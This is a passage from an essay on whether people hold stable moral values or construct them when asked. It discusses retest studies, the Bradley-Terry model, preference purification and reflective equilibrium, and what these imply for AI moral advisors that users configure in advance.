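The samples were small, and many people dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for this study, analysed the 52 who answered at least half the questions, and got all 600 answers from only 29. People who stay for two weeks of kidney questions may be more conscientious than most, which would make the results look too stable, or they may have become bored, which would make the results look too unstable. In the smaller study, 19 of the 30 recruits gave enough answers. Only one of its repeated pairs divided opinion much, and stability on that pair was about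 90%. None of the participants had anything at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might be more consistent or less consistent in their answers.

Carelessness doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the instability. On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for the pair described above. A pop-up window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so they rarely noticed having clicked on the wrong patient. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because one of the easy pairs differed in all five features and people were still 99% stable on it.

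### Fixed weights and noisy answers

The remaining explanation was that people waver when both patients seem about equally deserving. To test it, Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating from a series of paired choices how strongly each feature counts. The model gives each feature a weight, multiplies the weight by the difference between the patients on that feature, and adds up the results:

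D = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

Here each d is patient A's figure minus patient B's, and each β is the weight a particular person gives to that feature. The total, D, is the logarithm of the odds that she chooses A, so

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

If D is zero, she is equally likely to choose either patient. The further D is from zero, the more predictable she becomes.

The table applies the model to the contested pair above and to one of the easy pairs. The patients' details are from the study. The weights are invented, and this person ignores working hours and body weight, which keeps the sum short.

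| Feature | Weight | Contested pair: difference × weight | Easy pair: difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 0.1 | −10 × 0.1 = −1.0 | 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Elderly dependents | 0.9 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Years waiting | 0.35 | 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 | 2 × 0.35 = 0.7 |
| **Total (D)** | | **0.6** | **4.0** |
| **Chance of choosing A** | | **65%** | **98%** |

This person's weights never change, but she still gives the kidney to B about 7 times in 20 when she sees the contested pair. If researchers ask her about that pair on two different days, her answers will differ 46% of the time, compared with less than 4% for the easy pair.

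This is the noisy-retrieval explanation of instability. A person's values and their weights last, but she makes random errors when she applies them. This explanation adds the size of the error to the first umpire's view. It also explains how people can be almost perfectly consistent on some questions and erratic on others without having two kinds of value. A stability of 86% on a contested pair corresponds to a total of only about 1.8, so the weights behind that answer could be completely fixed. But a researcher who asks about a close call only once will often get the person's less frequent answer, even if her values are completely settled.

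If this explanation is right, people's answers should change mostly in close calls, and they did. For the contested pairs, Boerstler and colleagues compared the stability of each person's answers with the gap between her weighted totals for the two patients in the model. Answers were more stable when the gap was larger, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.54.

But part of that correlation is built in, because the weights come from the same people's answers, including their answers to the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the fitted weights will tend to put those patients close together, and she will then appear to have switched because they were close. A better test would estimate her weights from the other pairs and use them to predict how often she would switch on the repeated ones. Boerstler and colleagues also rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall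 size. In the model, a person who answers erratically has smaller weights overall, and rescaling removes that difference. The rescaled gaps therefore can't be used in the formula above to check whether people were as erratic as it predicts.

Close calls should also be unstable if people construct their answers, so the correlation fits both explanations. Someone choosing between two kidney patients by thinking first of the dependents and then of the waiting list may choose either patient when the considerations are balanced, but will usually choose the same one each time when they aren't.

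### One person in ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also tried to find out whether people used different weights in different sessions. They fitted a separate random forest (a model that combines many small decision trees) to each person's answers from each session. They used each model to predict that person's choice for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients, then counted how often the models' predictions matched.

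| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person in different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| A perfectly consistent rule in different sessions | 88.6% |

An imaginary participant with a perfectly consistent rule always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer, breaks ties by the number of dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to her answers from different sessions still disagree on more than 11% of pairs, because one session's answers aren't enough to identify her exact rule. For a real person, only the remaining nine percentage points of disagreement between sessions need another explanation.

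Boerstler and colleagues take those nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. This doesn't follow, because the imaginary participant never makes a mistake, and someone with fixed weights but noisy answers would also fall short of 88.6%. A fairer benchmark would keep the imaginary participant's weights fixed but have her give unusual answers as often as the real participants did. If real people's models still agreed less than hers, that would be evidence that people's weights had changed.

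The table probably understates how consistent people are when it shows them agreeing with themselves only six points more than with strangers. The comparisons between strangers used models built from all of each person's sessions, but the comparisons of a person with themselves used models built from one session each, which are more affected by odd answers.

### Values from one minute to the next

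People's general values might be more stable than their answers about particular cases, such as who should get a kidney or what to do in a trolley problem. The evidence comes mainly from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its questions ask how relevant considerations such as "whether someone suffered emotionally" are when people decide what is right or wrong. The other half ask how much they agree with statements such as "Justice is the most important requirement for a society."

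Answers to these questions don't seem much steadier than verdicts on dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite one study in which the correlations between two sittings ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity, and another in which they ranged from 0.46 to 0.75. The correlation they found for the dilemmas was 0.66, which is just below the first range and within the second. The thesis *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) compared judgments about dilemmas with answers to this questionnaire and to another one about morality and cooperation. All three were similarly stable on three different measures.

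Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, tested a much shorter period, giving students the questionnaire six times within 25 minutes. They analysed answers from 66 students. Students answered by dragging a slider, so they couldn't repeat a number they remembered. Average scores shifted after the first round and then settled, but individual students' answers kept changing slightly.

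The model that best fitted these small movements had two separate sources of variation, one for harm and fairness and the other for loyalty, authority and purity. If a student had only dragged every slider further to the right in one round, all five of her scores should have gone up together. Surdina and Sanborn conclude that moral values themselves vary from moment to moment, not only the way people use the scale.

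Noisy retrieval is consistent with this result if errors affect related values together. But then the error is that a student cares slightly more about harm and fairness for a few minutes and slightly less a few minutes later, which is close to what the constructive view claims. These shifts were small compared with the differences between students, so they would rarely have made one student's values look like another's.

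### Months and years

Opinions on public issues can be more stable than answers to dilemmas, particularly when people regard those opinions as moral. In *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, Luttrell and Togans (2020) surveyed 1,395 people twice, between two days and two months apart, about 19 topics ranging from coffee to same-sex marriage. They also asked how much people based each opinion on their moral beliefs. For example, two people may both dislike eating meat, one because she thinks it's wrong and the other because he dislikes the taste.

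A difference of one point between two people's first answers predicted a difference of 0.85 points in the second survey when people saw their opinion as strongly moral, and 0.73 points when they saw it as less moral. This gap was small overall and varied from topic to topic, but it remained after Luttrell and Togans accounted for people's certainty. It didn't depend on whether people in general regarded the topic as a moral one.

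These results support the view that some moral preferences are settled before anyone asks about them, but they don't show that people store those preferences. Luttrell and Togans define an attitude as a stored evaluation, so they assume storage from the start. In addition, survey respondents said whether they were for or against something, which doesn't require weighing one value against another.

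It is also less clear that moral opinions resist deliberate attempts to change them. Luttrell and Togans cite several experiments in which people held on to moral opinions more firmly than other opinions when faced with group pressure or arguments. However, in one later experiment, moral opinions were no more resistant than others to moral arguments, and another research team found no link between moral conviction and resistance to persuasion across several topics.

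Over longer periods, real change is harder to separate from poor measurement. Smith, Alford and colleagues, in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, measured the moral foundations of Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010, and found that they varied substantially between the two surveys. Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind moral foundations theory, objected in *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (2016) that the first survey had used only two questions for each foundation, which he considered too crude a measure to show whether the foundations had changed.

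A standard formula shows how much difference this could make. Random error in two measurements lowers the correlation between them, so that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first × reliability of second)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. In a large dataset of his own, Haidt found an average reliability of 0.53 for the two-question version and 0.71 for the four-question version that the twins answered the second time. If nobody's values had changed, the observed correlation would be about √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61.

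Smith and colleagues had defended the short version by showing that its scores correlated with those from the longer one at between 0.73 and 0.88. But the longer version included the same two questions, and Haidt showed that this kind of overlap alone can produce a high correlation. He generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. Haidt has an interest in defending the theory, but his criticism is sound, so the twin study can't show whether people's values changed.

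Haidt's reply also raises a problem with asking people to state their values directly. Every question in the first survey asked how relevant a consideration is. According to Haidt, some people rate everything highly on such questions, and less educated people find the questions particularly hard. He adds that the questions may measure people's theories about how they make moral judgments, which can be wrong. A person could therefore give very stable answers about her values that don't match how she judges actual cases.

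*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* followed students through four years of college and measured what they felt morally obliged to do and what they decided to do. Both were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.52 for obligations and 0.53 for decisions. These estimates correct for random error in individual questions, so such error is unlikely to explain why the correlations are so far below 1. Some students must have changed relative to others, unless a passing mood affected all of a student's answers on a given day.

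The correlation between the obligations students felt in their first year and the decisions they made in their last was only 0.14. Even with their first-year decisions, the correlation was 0.41. Software that recorded a first-year student's sense of obligation would have predicted her decisions as a senior poorly, although she might still have thought the earlier standard was right.

### Telling construction from noisy retrieval

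Repeating a question can show how much people's answers vary, but not why. People may construct even a stable answer, as Bettman, Luce and Payne argued, and the kidney example shows that answers may change even when a person's weights are fixed. To tell construction from fixed weights, researchers have to look at the pattern of the changes.

Comparing answers from the same session with answers from different sessions could help show why a person's answers vary. If she has fixed weights and makes independent errors, two answers ten minutes apart should be no more alike than two answers ten days apart. If her answers depend on what is on her mind that day, those from the same session should be more alike. If her values are gradually changing, agreement should decline steadily as the gap between sessions grows. Boerstler and colleagues' larger study asked about each repeated pair twice a session,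 so its data could be used for this comparison. However, people might also repeat an answer within a session because they remember what they said.

If changes in a person's answers are random errors, nothing should predict their direction. She should be pushed towards patient A as often after visiting an elderly relative as on other days. If she favours patients with elderly dependents more often after such visits, her circumstances are affecting her answers. The experiments on wording and order have found changes in a predictable direction, which independent errors can't explain. As with the gambles, a defender of stored values could call one of the answers biased, but would need an independent reason to say which.

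The most direct test would compare a person's average answer in two settings. Errors cancel out over many repetitions, so if her weights are fixed and nothing biases her answers, her average should be the same in both settings. If the setting helps form her preference, her averages should differ, and asking more often would make the difference clearer.

This would take many answers. If someone chooses patient A 65% of the time in the long run, the share in any 20 answers will typically be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, and in any 200 answers by about 3 points. A setting that raised that share from 65% to 75% would be hard to detect with 20 answers in each setting and fairly easy with 200, but by then the person would have seen the same two patients 400 times and would probably have made up their mind.

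## What bias and true values mean if preferences are constructed

An experiment can show that a person's answers differ between two settings, but a researcher also needs a standard to compare an answer with before calling it biased. At least four standards are possible, and only one of them requires the person to have had a preference before anyone asked.

### Four standards for one answer

A respondent in the trolley experiments might approve of throwing the switch if she judges that case first, but disapprove if she has just condemned pushing the man off the footbridge.

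Someone who believes in moral truths can compare her answers with the truth. If throwing the switch is permissible, the footbridge case led her into error, and if it is wrong, the footbridge case corrected her. Her answer can be right or wrong even if she constructed it when asked, just as a person who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head constructs the answer on the spot and 408 is still correct. So people who construct their moral preferences can still be biased in this sense, provided that there are moral truths. But people who disagree about the switch will also disagree about which order of the cases caused the error.

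Defenders of stored values judge whether a respondent's answer is biased by comparing it with the verdict she held before the survey. Suppose she decided years ago that throwing the switch is right, but says it is wrong after reading the footbridge case first. By this standard, the order of the cases biased her answer. If she had never thought about the switch case, she had no earlier verdict to distort, so her answer is not biased whichever case she reads first. The standard therefore cannot identify bias when people construct their preferences from scratch.

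We can also compare her answer with what she concludes after learning that the order of the cases affected it. If she says the order shouldn't have mattered, its effect was a bias, because she herself considers the order irrelevant. But she might say that the footbridge case made her notice that the person on the side track is in no danger until somebody throws the switch. In that case the order helped her find a reason, and she needn't call her disapproval biased.

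The least demanding standard is coherence. She can't consistently approve and disapprove of the same act, but settling on either answer would remove the contradiction. Her verdict on the footbridge case is compatible with both answers. She could disapprove of flipping the switch because she thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save five, or approve of it because she accepts the doctrine of double effect and the death on the side track is only a side effect.

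The standards can also conflict. Someone who grew up despising foreigners may have stored that attitude for decades but reject it whenever she thinks about it. If she reports it faithfully, her answer is accurate by the standard of stored values but biased by the standard of reflection. Anyone designing a moral advisor to remove bias therefore has to choose which standard to use.

### Hidden values or none

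Liu and colleagues leave it unclear whether true moral values are hidden or don't exist. The two readings give different results at each step of their argument:

| Step | True values exist but are hidden | There are no true values |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The processes behind moral judgments shift | The shifts add error to people's reports | The shifts change what people value |
| 2. They also shift while a user configures the advisor | Her settings contain error | Her settings are one construction among many |
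| 3. She can never accurately report her true values | This follows only if the error is large | This is true, but only because she has nothing to report |
| 4. People rebuild their values as they need them | They rebuild their answers, and their values stay the same | They rebuild the values themselves |
| 5. Settings entered in advance will not track her | Better measurement might solve this | Her later judgments will differ from her settings, but may be no better |

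If the values are hidden, the problem is how to measure them. Liu and colleagues would then have to show that the error is large and that careful questioning cannot reduce it.

If there are no true values, nobody can misreport them. The objection that a user is biased when she configures her advisor then fails, at least if "biased" means that she departs from her true values. She constructs the values she enters on a quiet Sunday just as much as she constructs her judgment in the supermarket on Monday. There is still a good argument for letting her override the software on Monday, because she has more information with the actual eggs and prices in front of her. That argument doesn't assume she has true values.

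The moderate constructive view combines the two readings, since on that view people store their values but not how they weigh them against each other. The third step would then be false for the egg shopper's list of values, and true only in the trivial sense for the exact weights of those values.

She might try to settle the weights by asking which values she wants to have. She might find that she cares more about the price than about the hens, and wish she didn't. Liu and colleagues think people construct such meta-preferences too. They also think an advisor would have trouble with a user who wanted her moral values to be consistent, because when one value changed, it would be unclear how to resolve its contradictions with the others.

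However, some meta-preferences are probably much more stable than the values they concern. A person can want her verdicts not to depend on the order of the questions without weighing competing considerations, and she is unlikely to change her mind about this next week. But if her verdicts do change with the order, she can't use this preference to decide which one to keep.

### Averaging needs a neutral centre

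Even if a person is never free of bias, her answers could be accurate enough to use if researchers could average the bias away. If she has a true value v, one can write her answer as

answer = v + b + e

where b is the push from the setting and e is random error. Asking her many times in the same setting averages out e and leaves b as it was. Averaging over several settings removes b only if the pushes add up to zero, so the settings have to lie evenly around a neutral centre.

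It is hard to know whether people's stated values are free of bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Others chose between the mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the same sums, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers.

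The midpoint, $5.12, is right only if selling inflates the value by as much as choosing deflates it. If choosing is the accurate method, the midpoint is $2 too high. A researcher who used three versions of the selling question and one of the choosing question could get an average of $6.12, and recruiting more students wouldn't correct this. Infante and colleagues accept that the gap looks irrational, but point out that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. If the students had no true value for the mug, the average reflects only the researcher's selection of questions.

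The economist Bernheim would leave such conflicts unresolved. He finds the idea of constructed preferences more convincing than the alternatives and considers "true preferences" a fiction, though possibly a useful one in economic models. If the price someone puts on an object varies between $3 and $5, and there is no reason to disregard any of her answers, he concludes only that its worth to her lies in that range. More generally, he treats one option as better for her than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available.

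This rule gives the egg shopper usable advice even if her answers vary a lot. Suppose she values better conditions for the hens at anything from 50p to £2 a carton, depending on how she is asked. If free-range eggs cost 30p more than the others, all her answers favour buying them. If they cost £3 more, none do. Her answers conflict only when the difference is between 50p and £2, and software could alert her to that. The range still depends on which questions the researcher asks, but extra questions can widen it but not narrow it, whereas they can raise or lower an average.

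### The inner rational agent

Economists have argued for years about what to do when people's choices depend on irrelevant details. In an example by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, customers in a cafeteria tend to pick whatever food is most prominent on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want the cafeteria's director to arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They call a decision bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Trying to work out what people would prefer without these limitations is called preference purification.

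Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell distorts decisions, but nobody has explained how the agent inside forms its preferences or why those preferences should be consistent. We would need the same explanation for the "true" moral values of a person free of all bias.

To test the idea, they imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly what cake does for pleasure and what fruit does for health. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he can follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. If rationality required him to rank every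 pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to call that ranking Joe's true preference.

They do allow that some choices are plainly mistakes. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same product, and many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Price gives those options an objective ranking, which cake and fruit don't have. Bernheim extends this idea to choices based on misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, when it contains pears. She has made a mistake even if she never had a complete ranking of fruit. Similarly, the meadow on the egg carton misleads the shopper if it makes her believe that the hens live outdoors when they don't. The trolley respondent is different, because she has the facts right in both orders.

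Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defended purified preferences against the charge that they have no basis in psychology. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude from this that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, without imagining an agent inside him.

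In a reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) described Joe more fully. He cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to his resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking him which setting best represents his true self doesn't help, because his idea of his true self may depend on the setting too.

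This reply works for the Joe they describe, who sometimes regrets choosing the cake and sometimes regrets choosing the fruit. But another customer might regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, at his desk and on the way out of the cafeteria, and never regret the fruit. That would be good evidence that he rejects his choice of cake on reflection, whatever the setting. Researchers could find out whether a person has a settled verdict of this kind, and the answer will differ between people and between questions.

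Other economists and philosophers have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes became coherent with as little change as possible. The definition assumes nothing about the reasoning that produced those attitudes. It adds a rule for choosing between repairs to the standard of coherence, but the paper acknowledges that two repairs may be equally small. The trolley respondent, for example, could drop either of her verdicts on the switch. Thoma (2021) considers the critique of inner agents powerful, but argues that the framework Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel can survive it if economists rethink the basis for measuring welfare without paternalism.

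Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, ask who gets to decide what is irrelevant. They define the context of a choice as

C = M \ R

where M is everything that influences the choice, R is everything relevant to it, and C is whatever belongs to M but not to R. If a dessert's place on the buffet affects what a diner takes, but has no bearing on which dessert is better for him, it belongs to C. Economists usually draw up R themselves. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would leave it to the diner, and they see no reason to give special authority to an imaginary version of him who chooses outside any context. They want people to become aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice, so that they can compare the judgments they would make in each.

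For the trolley respondent, that would mean learning how she answers in both orders and then deciding what to make of her answers. She might still be undecided, but the order would no longer influence her without her knowledge.

### Judges without human limits

Philosophers have often tried to define correct moral judgment by imagining someone better placed to judge. Firth's ideal observer can picture every alternative and its consequences at once, so the order of two trolley cases could not affect it. A respondent whose answers depend on that order is biased in the clear sense that she responds to something an ideal observer would not.

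The first complaint in *The Moral Psychology Behind Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, 2023) is that no human being could be such an observer. That isn't a serious problem for a definition, since people can tell that one drawing is rounder than another even though nobody can draw a perfect circle. Consistency is a more serious problem. Any two actions differ in some respect, so to treat similar cases alike, the observer must already know which differences matter. The trolley respondent doesn't know whether pushing a man differs in any important way from diverting a trolley towards him.

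Picturing everything at once may also not be a neutral way to judge. Bartels's students paid more attention to the number of deaths when they saw two officials side by side than when they judged each official alone. If an ideal observer is otherwise like a normal human being, as Firth stipulates, seeing all the options together might affect its judgment in the same way. It would be free of order effects, but it would always judge the options side by side.

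Full-information accounts of a person's good have a related problem. They hold that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each life open to her would be like. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel argued that nobody could have all this knowledge at once. Part of what it is like to live in an Amish community, for instance, is never having known the alternatives, so someone who already knows them can't experience that life as its members do. She might try the lives one after another, but each would change how she experienced the next.

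Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring so much information could also change a person's character. Her concerns might become so different that her earlier self would have no reason to accept her advice. Both philosophers were writing about what makes a life go well, but their objections also apply to moral values if those too are supposed to be whatever a fully informed version of the person would endorse. The egg shopper's conclusions might depend on whether she visited a farm with caged hens before or after talking to a family that can't afford free-range eggs.

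### Whether reflection ends in the same place

John Rawls proposed a more human standard. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes with confidence when she isn't upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. She then revises her judgments and principles to bring them into agreement, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He didn't claim that everyone would reach the same equilibrium. For the trolley respondent, the more pressing question is whether the same person would reach the same equilibrium every time.

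She may be drawn to three claims that can't all be true. It is permissible to throw the switch, it is wrong to push the man, and there is no morally important difference between the two acts. Suppose that she considers the claims one at a time, keeps whatever she has already accepted, and rejects the last one because it contradicts the others:

| Claim she considers last | Where she ends up |
|---|---|
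| The switch is permissible | Both acts are wrong |
| The push is wrong | Both acts are permissible |
| There is no important difference | Only the push is wrong, and something distinguishes the acts |

All three results are coherent, and the order alone determines which one she reaches. The order would not matter if she always gave up the claim she was least sure of and her confidence in each claim stayed the same. But the experiments suggest that only her view of the push is likely to stay steady, so she would probably keep that view and could either keep or give up the others.

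People with more time might do better. They could return to the cases in a different order, notice that their opinion had changed, and look for the reason. Researchers could test this by giving people different starting cases, letting them reflect for weeks, and checking whether those who started with different cases end up further apart than those who started with the same ones.

If the starting point still mattered after all that reflection, a person would have no single reflective verdict on the switch, but she could have one on many other questions. Russ Shafer-Landau, for example, would presumably condemn torturing a child whatever order he reflected in. One could reasonably treat the conclusions a person reaches in every order as her reflective values and the others as open, much as Bernheim does with choices.

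### Constructivism about moral truth

Some philosophers, called constructivists, think that moral truths are the product of a procedure. Their view is easy to confuse with the psychological claim that people construct their preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces constructivism with a question adapted from Plato: are actions wrong because people take them to be wrong, or do people take them to be wrong because they are? Realists give the second answer and constructivists the first, usually with the qualification that people must be judging under the right conditions.

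Rawls applied this idea to justice. In what he called the original position, people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, sex, talents or religion. He held that there are no facts about justice apart from this procedure. Like the third umpire, whose calls make pitches balls or strikes, the people choosing create the answer rather than discover it.

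But the people behind the veil can't choose just any principles, whereas the third umpire can call a pitch however he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that Rawls designed the original position to protect against bias. If a rich man supports low taxes because he is rich, he is influenced by a fact the veil would hide from him. His opinion is biased even though, on Rawls's theory, there was no truth about justice before the procedure. So an opinion can be biased even without a truth that exists independently of all choosing, as long as a procedure rules some influences out.

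Sharon Street's version is closer to the psychological claim. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given certain formal requirements such as consistency. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else might have no reason to stop. Christine Korsgaard, inspired by Kant, argues instead that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, so consistent reasoning leads even a Caligula to ordinary moral duties.

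If Street is right, the psychology could affect what a person has reason to do. Suppose the trolley respondent's values support throwing the switch on Monday and refusing on Tuesday, and nothing else in her outlook decides between them. There may then be no truth about what she has reason to do, or a different truth each day. Under realism or Korsgaard's theory, her wavering would not change the truth, though it would make the truth harder for her to find.

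Neither kind of constructivism implies the other. A realist can accept that people form most of their moral opinions on the spot, and Street's theory would still apply to someone who had memorized all their values in childhood. The experiments on wording and order therefore can't show that there are no moral truths. They count against true values only if "true values" means rankings that people already have before they are asked.

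### Whether variation is a fault

Liu and colleagues defend variation in moral judgment partly by arguing that no way of picturing an event is objectively better than another. This is plausible when the pictures contain the same information. Picturing an epidemic by the number who live may be no better or worse than picturing it by the number who die. But pictures often differ in what they leave out. The shopper who wrongly thinks her eggs come from hens in a meadow has a worse picture than one who has seen the cages, and she would agree once she had seen them.

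One of Liu and colleagues' examples suggests that people's own reflection can provide a standard. People usually consider what someone caused and intended before blaming him, but they give these factors less weight when he belongs to another group. Liu and colleagues cite this to show how the situation changes what people take into account. Yet many of those people would be embarrassed to learn that they had ignored a man's intentions because he was an outsider. On reflection, they would think they had understood his actions less well.

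They are more convincing when they say that people need flexible judgment. A rule against all violence would forbid tackling an armed attacker, and values conflict so often that a person who gave equal attention to all of them might never decide anything. Selective attention lets her see a problem in one way and act. But a useful ability can have useless side effects, just as a visual system that is extremely good at judging distance and size still produces optical illusions. To show that a particular change in judgment is valuable, one has to say what the person gains from it. She gains a lot from changing her mind when she learns that a man is armed, but there is no obvious benefit in changing it because survey questions appear in a different order.

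Liu and colleagues think the evidence fits moral particularism, a view the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended. Particularists hold that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, for example, but a torturer's pleasure makes his act worse. If particularists are right, no fixed list of weights could describe how a good person judges, and software that relied on one would give bad advice even to a user whose judgments were stable.

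This is a serious objection to fixed weights, but it doesn't justify most of the variation in the experiments. A particularist believes that the relevance of a feature depends on the other features of the case. The trolley, the switch and the people on the tracks are the same whichever case the respondent reads first, so a particularist can also call the order effect a bias. She could add that reading the footbridge case may help someone notice what matters about the switch, but the reason for the verdict would have been in the switch case all along.

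The fit between particularism and psychology is also weaker evidence for particularism than it seems. People's judgments may vary with context because moral reasons do, or because people are easily distracted. Particularism endorses variable judgments, so it would fit the data in either case.

Their last point is that people have mistaken theories about their own morality. When people blame someone, they are especially sensitive to whether he caused the harm, whether he intended or could control it, and how bad it was. When they praise someone, they care more about his motive. Yet most people believe that praise and blame work the same way, or should. A user might therefore tell her advisor to assign both by the same rule, and then find its advice hard to accept.

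Liu and colleagues compare this to asking software which emotions to feel without understanding what emotions are for. They say that blame serves mainly to punish, while praise serves mainly to build relationships, so judging the two differently is neither irrational nor a failure to live up to one's ideals. The finding is good evidence that the principles people state can differ from the ones they follow. It is consistent with Haidt's suspicion that questions about values partly measure people's theories of how they judge.

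It is much weaker as a defence of the asymmetry. Favouring one's own group probably also serves a social function, and many people who do it wish they didn't. The egalitarian with racist intuitions in Giubilini and Savulescu's example would also find it hard to follow her principles, which is why she wants help. A user who learns how differently she praises and blames may decide the difference is sensible and drop her rule, or she may keep the rule and try to judge by it.

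## Asking people to set their moral values in advance

Advance configuration means asking people to state or set their values before the decisions those values will apply to. For example, someone using software to help decide whom to praise or blame has to choose a rule before anyone has acted. Medicine has the longest record of advance configuration, because doctors and lawyers have spent decades encouraging people to write down what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

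### Principles or weights

In the design by Giubilini and Savulescu, the user either states her principles or answers questions about cases, and the software works out rules from her answers. It stores these principles or rules for later use. In one of their examples, a diner looking for a restaurant picks animal welfare from a range of ethical criteria. The software records this as her principle and keeps using it to choose restaurants for her.

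In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015), Savulescu and Maslen had already proposed a moral AI tailored to its user. They argued that it would preserve the variety of people's values and make the user more autonomous by helping her overcome her psychological limitations. According to Liu and colleagues, the user ranks or weights the values on a list that comes with the software.

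| | Stating principles | Weighting a list |
|---|---|---|
| What the user forms at set-up | A rule, or verdicts on sample cases | A rank or number for each value on the list |
| What may differ when she uses it | How she understands the rule, what exceptions she would make, and which other principles she thinks apply | How much each value counts, and whether something missing from the list matters |

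Principles leave a lot for the software to interpret. The diner may have picked animal welfare because she was with a vegetarian friend, and on another evening she might care more about what the restaurant pays its waiters. A principle can also conflict with limits the designers built in. Liu and colleagues imagine a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses, but whose software has a general rule against racial discrimination. She would probably say the rule doesn't apply to her case, but the software can't recognise the exception unless somebody anticipated it.

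With weighted values, the software can always settle such conflicts by arithmetic. But the user has to give a number to how much each value matters relative to the others, which is the part she is least likely to have worked out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weighting a list may seem more realistic, because people hold several competing values, but they raise the same objection to it.

### When a shifted weight changes the advice

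Suppose the user sits on a committee that must choose between two vaccination programmes. Programme A is cheap and quick but misses the remote villages, so it scores 4 on equality and 9 on efficiency. Programme B reaches the villages at a higher cost and scores 8 and 6. If she gives equality a weight of w and efficiency the rest, the totals are

A = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

B = 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w

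| Weight on equality | Total for A | Total for B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.2 | B |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 6.9 | 6.9 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | A |

If she entered 0.6 last year and would say 0.5 today, her setting is out of date but the advice is still right, because a shift matters only if it crosses 3/7. Suppose her weight varies from day to day and is normally distributed around an average of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It will fall below 3/7 on about 4% of days. If her average is 0.45, with the same standard deviation, it will fall below 3/7 on about 42% of days.

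When two options score closely, advice that is wrong by today's weights also tends to be only slightly wrong. If she would now say 0.4, software still using 0.6 recommends B, which scores 6.8 by her present weights, against 7.0 for A. If she would now say 0.3, B scores 0.9 points less than A, which is more serious. A user's values can therefore move some way from her settings and the software will still serve her fairly well. Liu and colleagues don't account for this in their argument.

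An advisor makes many recommendations, and each choice has its own tipping point. If the tipping points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.1 in her weight changes about a tenth of her recommendations on choices between these two values. Each change might be small, but they could all go the same way, for example against the remote villages.

The other complication is that a weight means little until the user knows what a point is worth. Suppose the designers stretch the efficiency scale so that B scores 3 on it instead of 6, while A keeps its 9. B's total becomes 3 + 5w, and the tipping point moves from 3/7 to 0.6. The user who entered 0.6 now gets a tie, though neither she nor the programmes have changed. Even people whose values never change can hardly say what weights they want if they aren't told the range of options those weights will be applied to.

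### Knowing when to update

Users can change their settings, but Liu and colleagues argue that people will find it hard to tell when they need to. Some evidence from medicine supports this. In *Enough*, a critique of living wills, Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) cite research showing that people have trouble recognizing that their views have changed. They conclude that people will often fail to amend the instructions they have left for their doctors.

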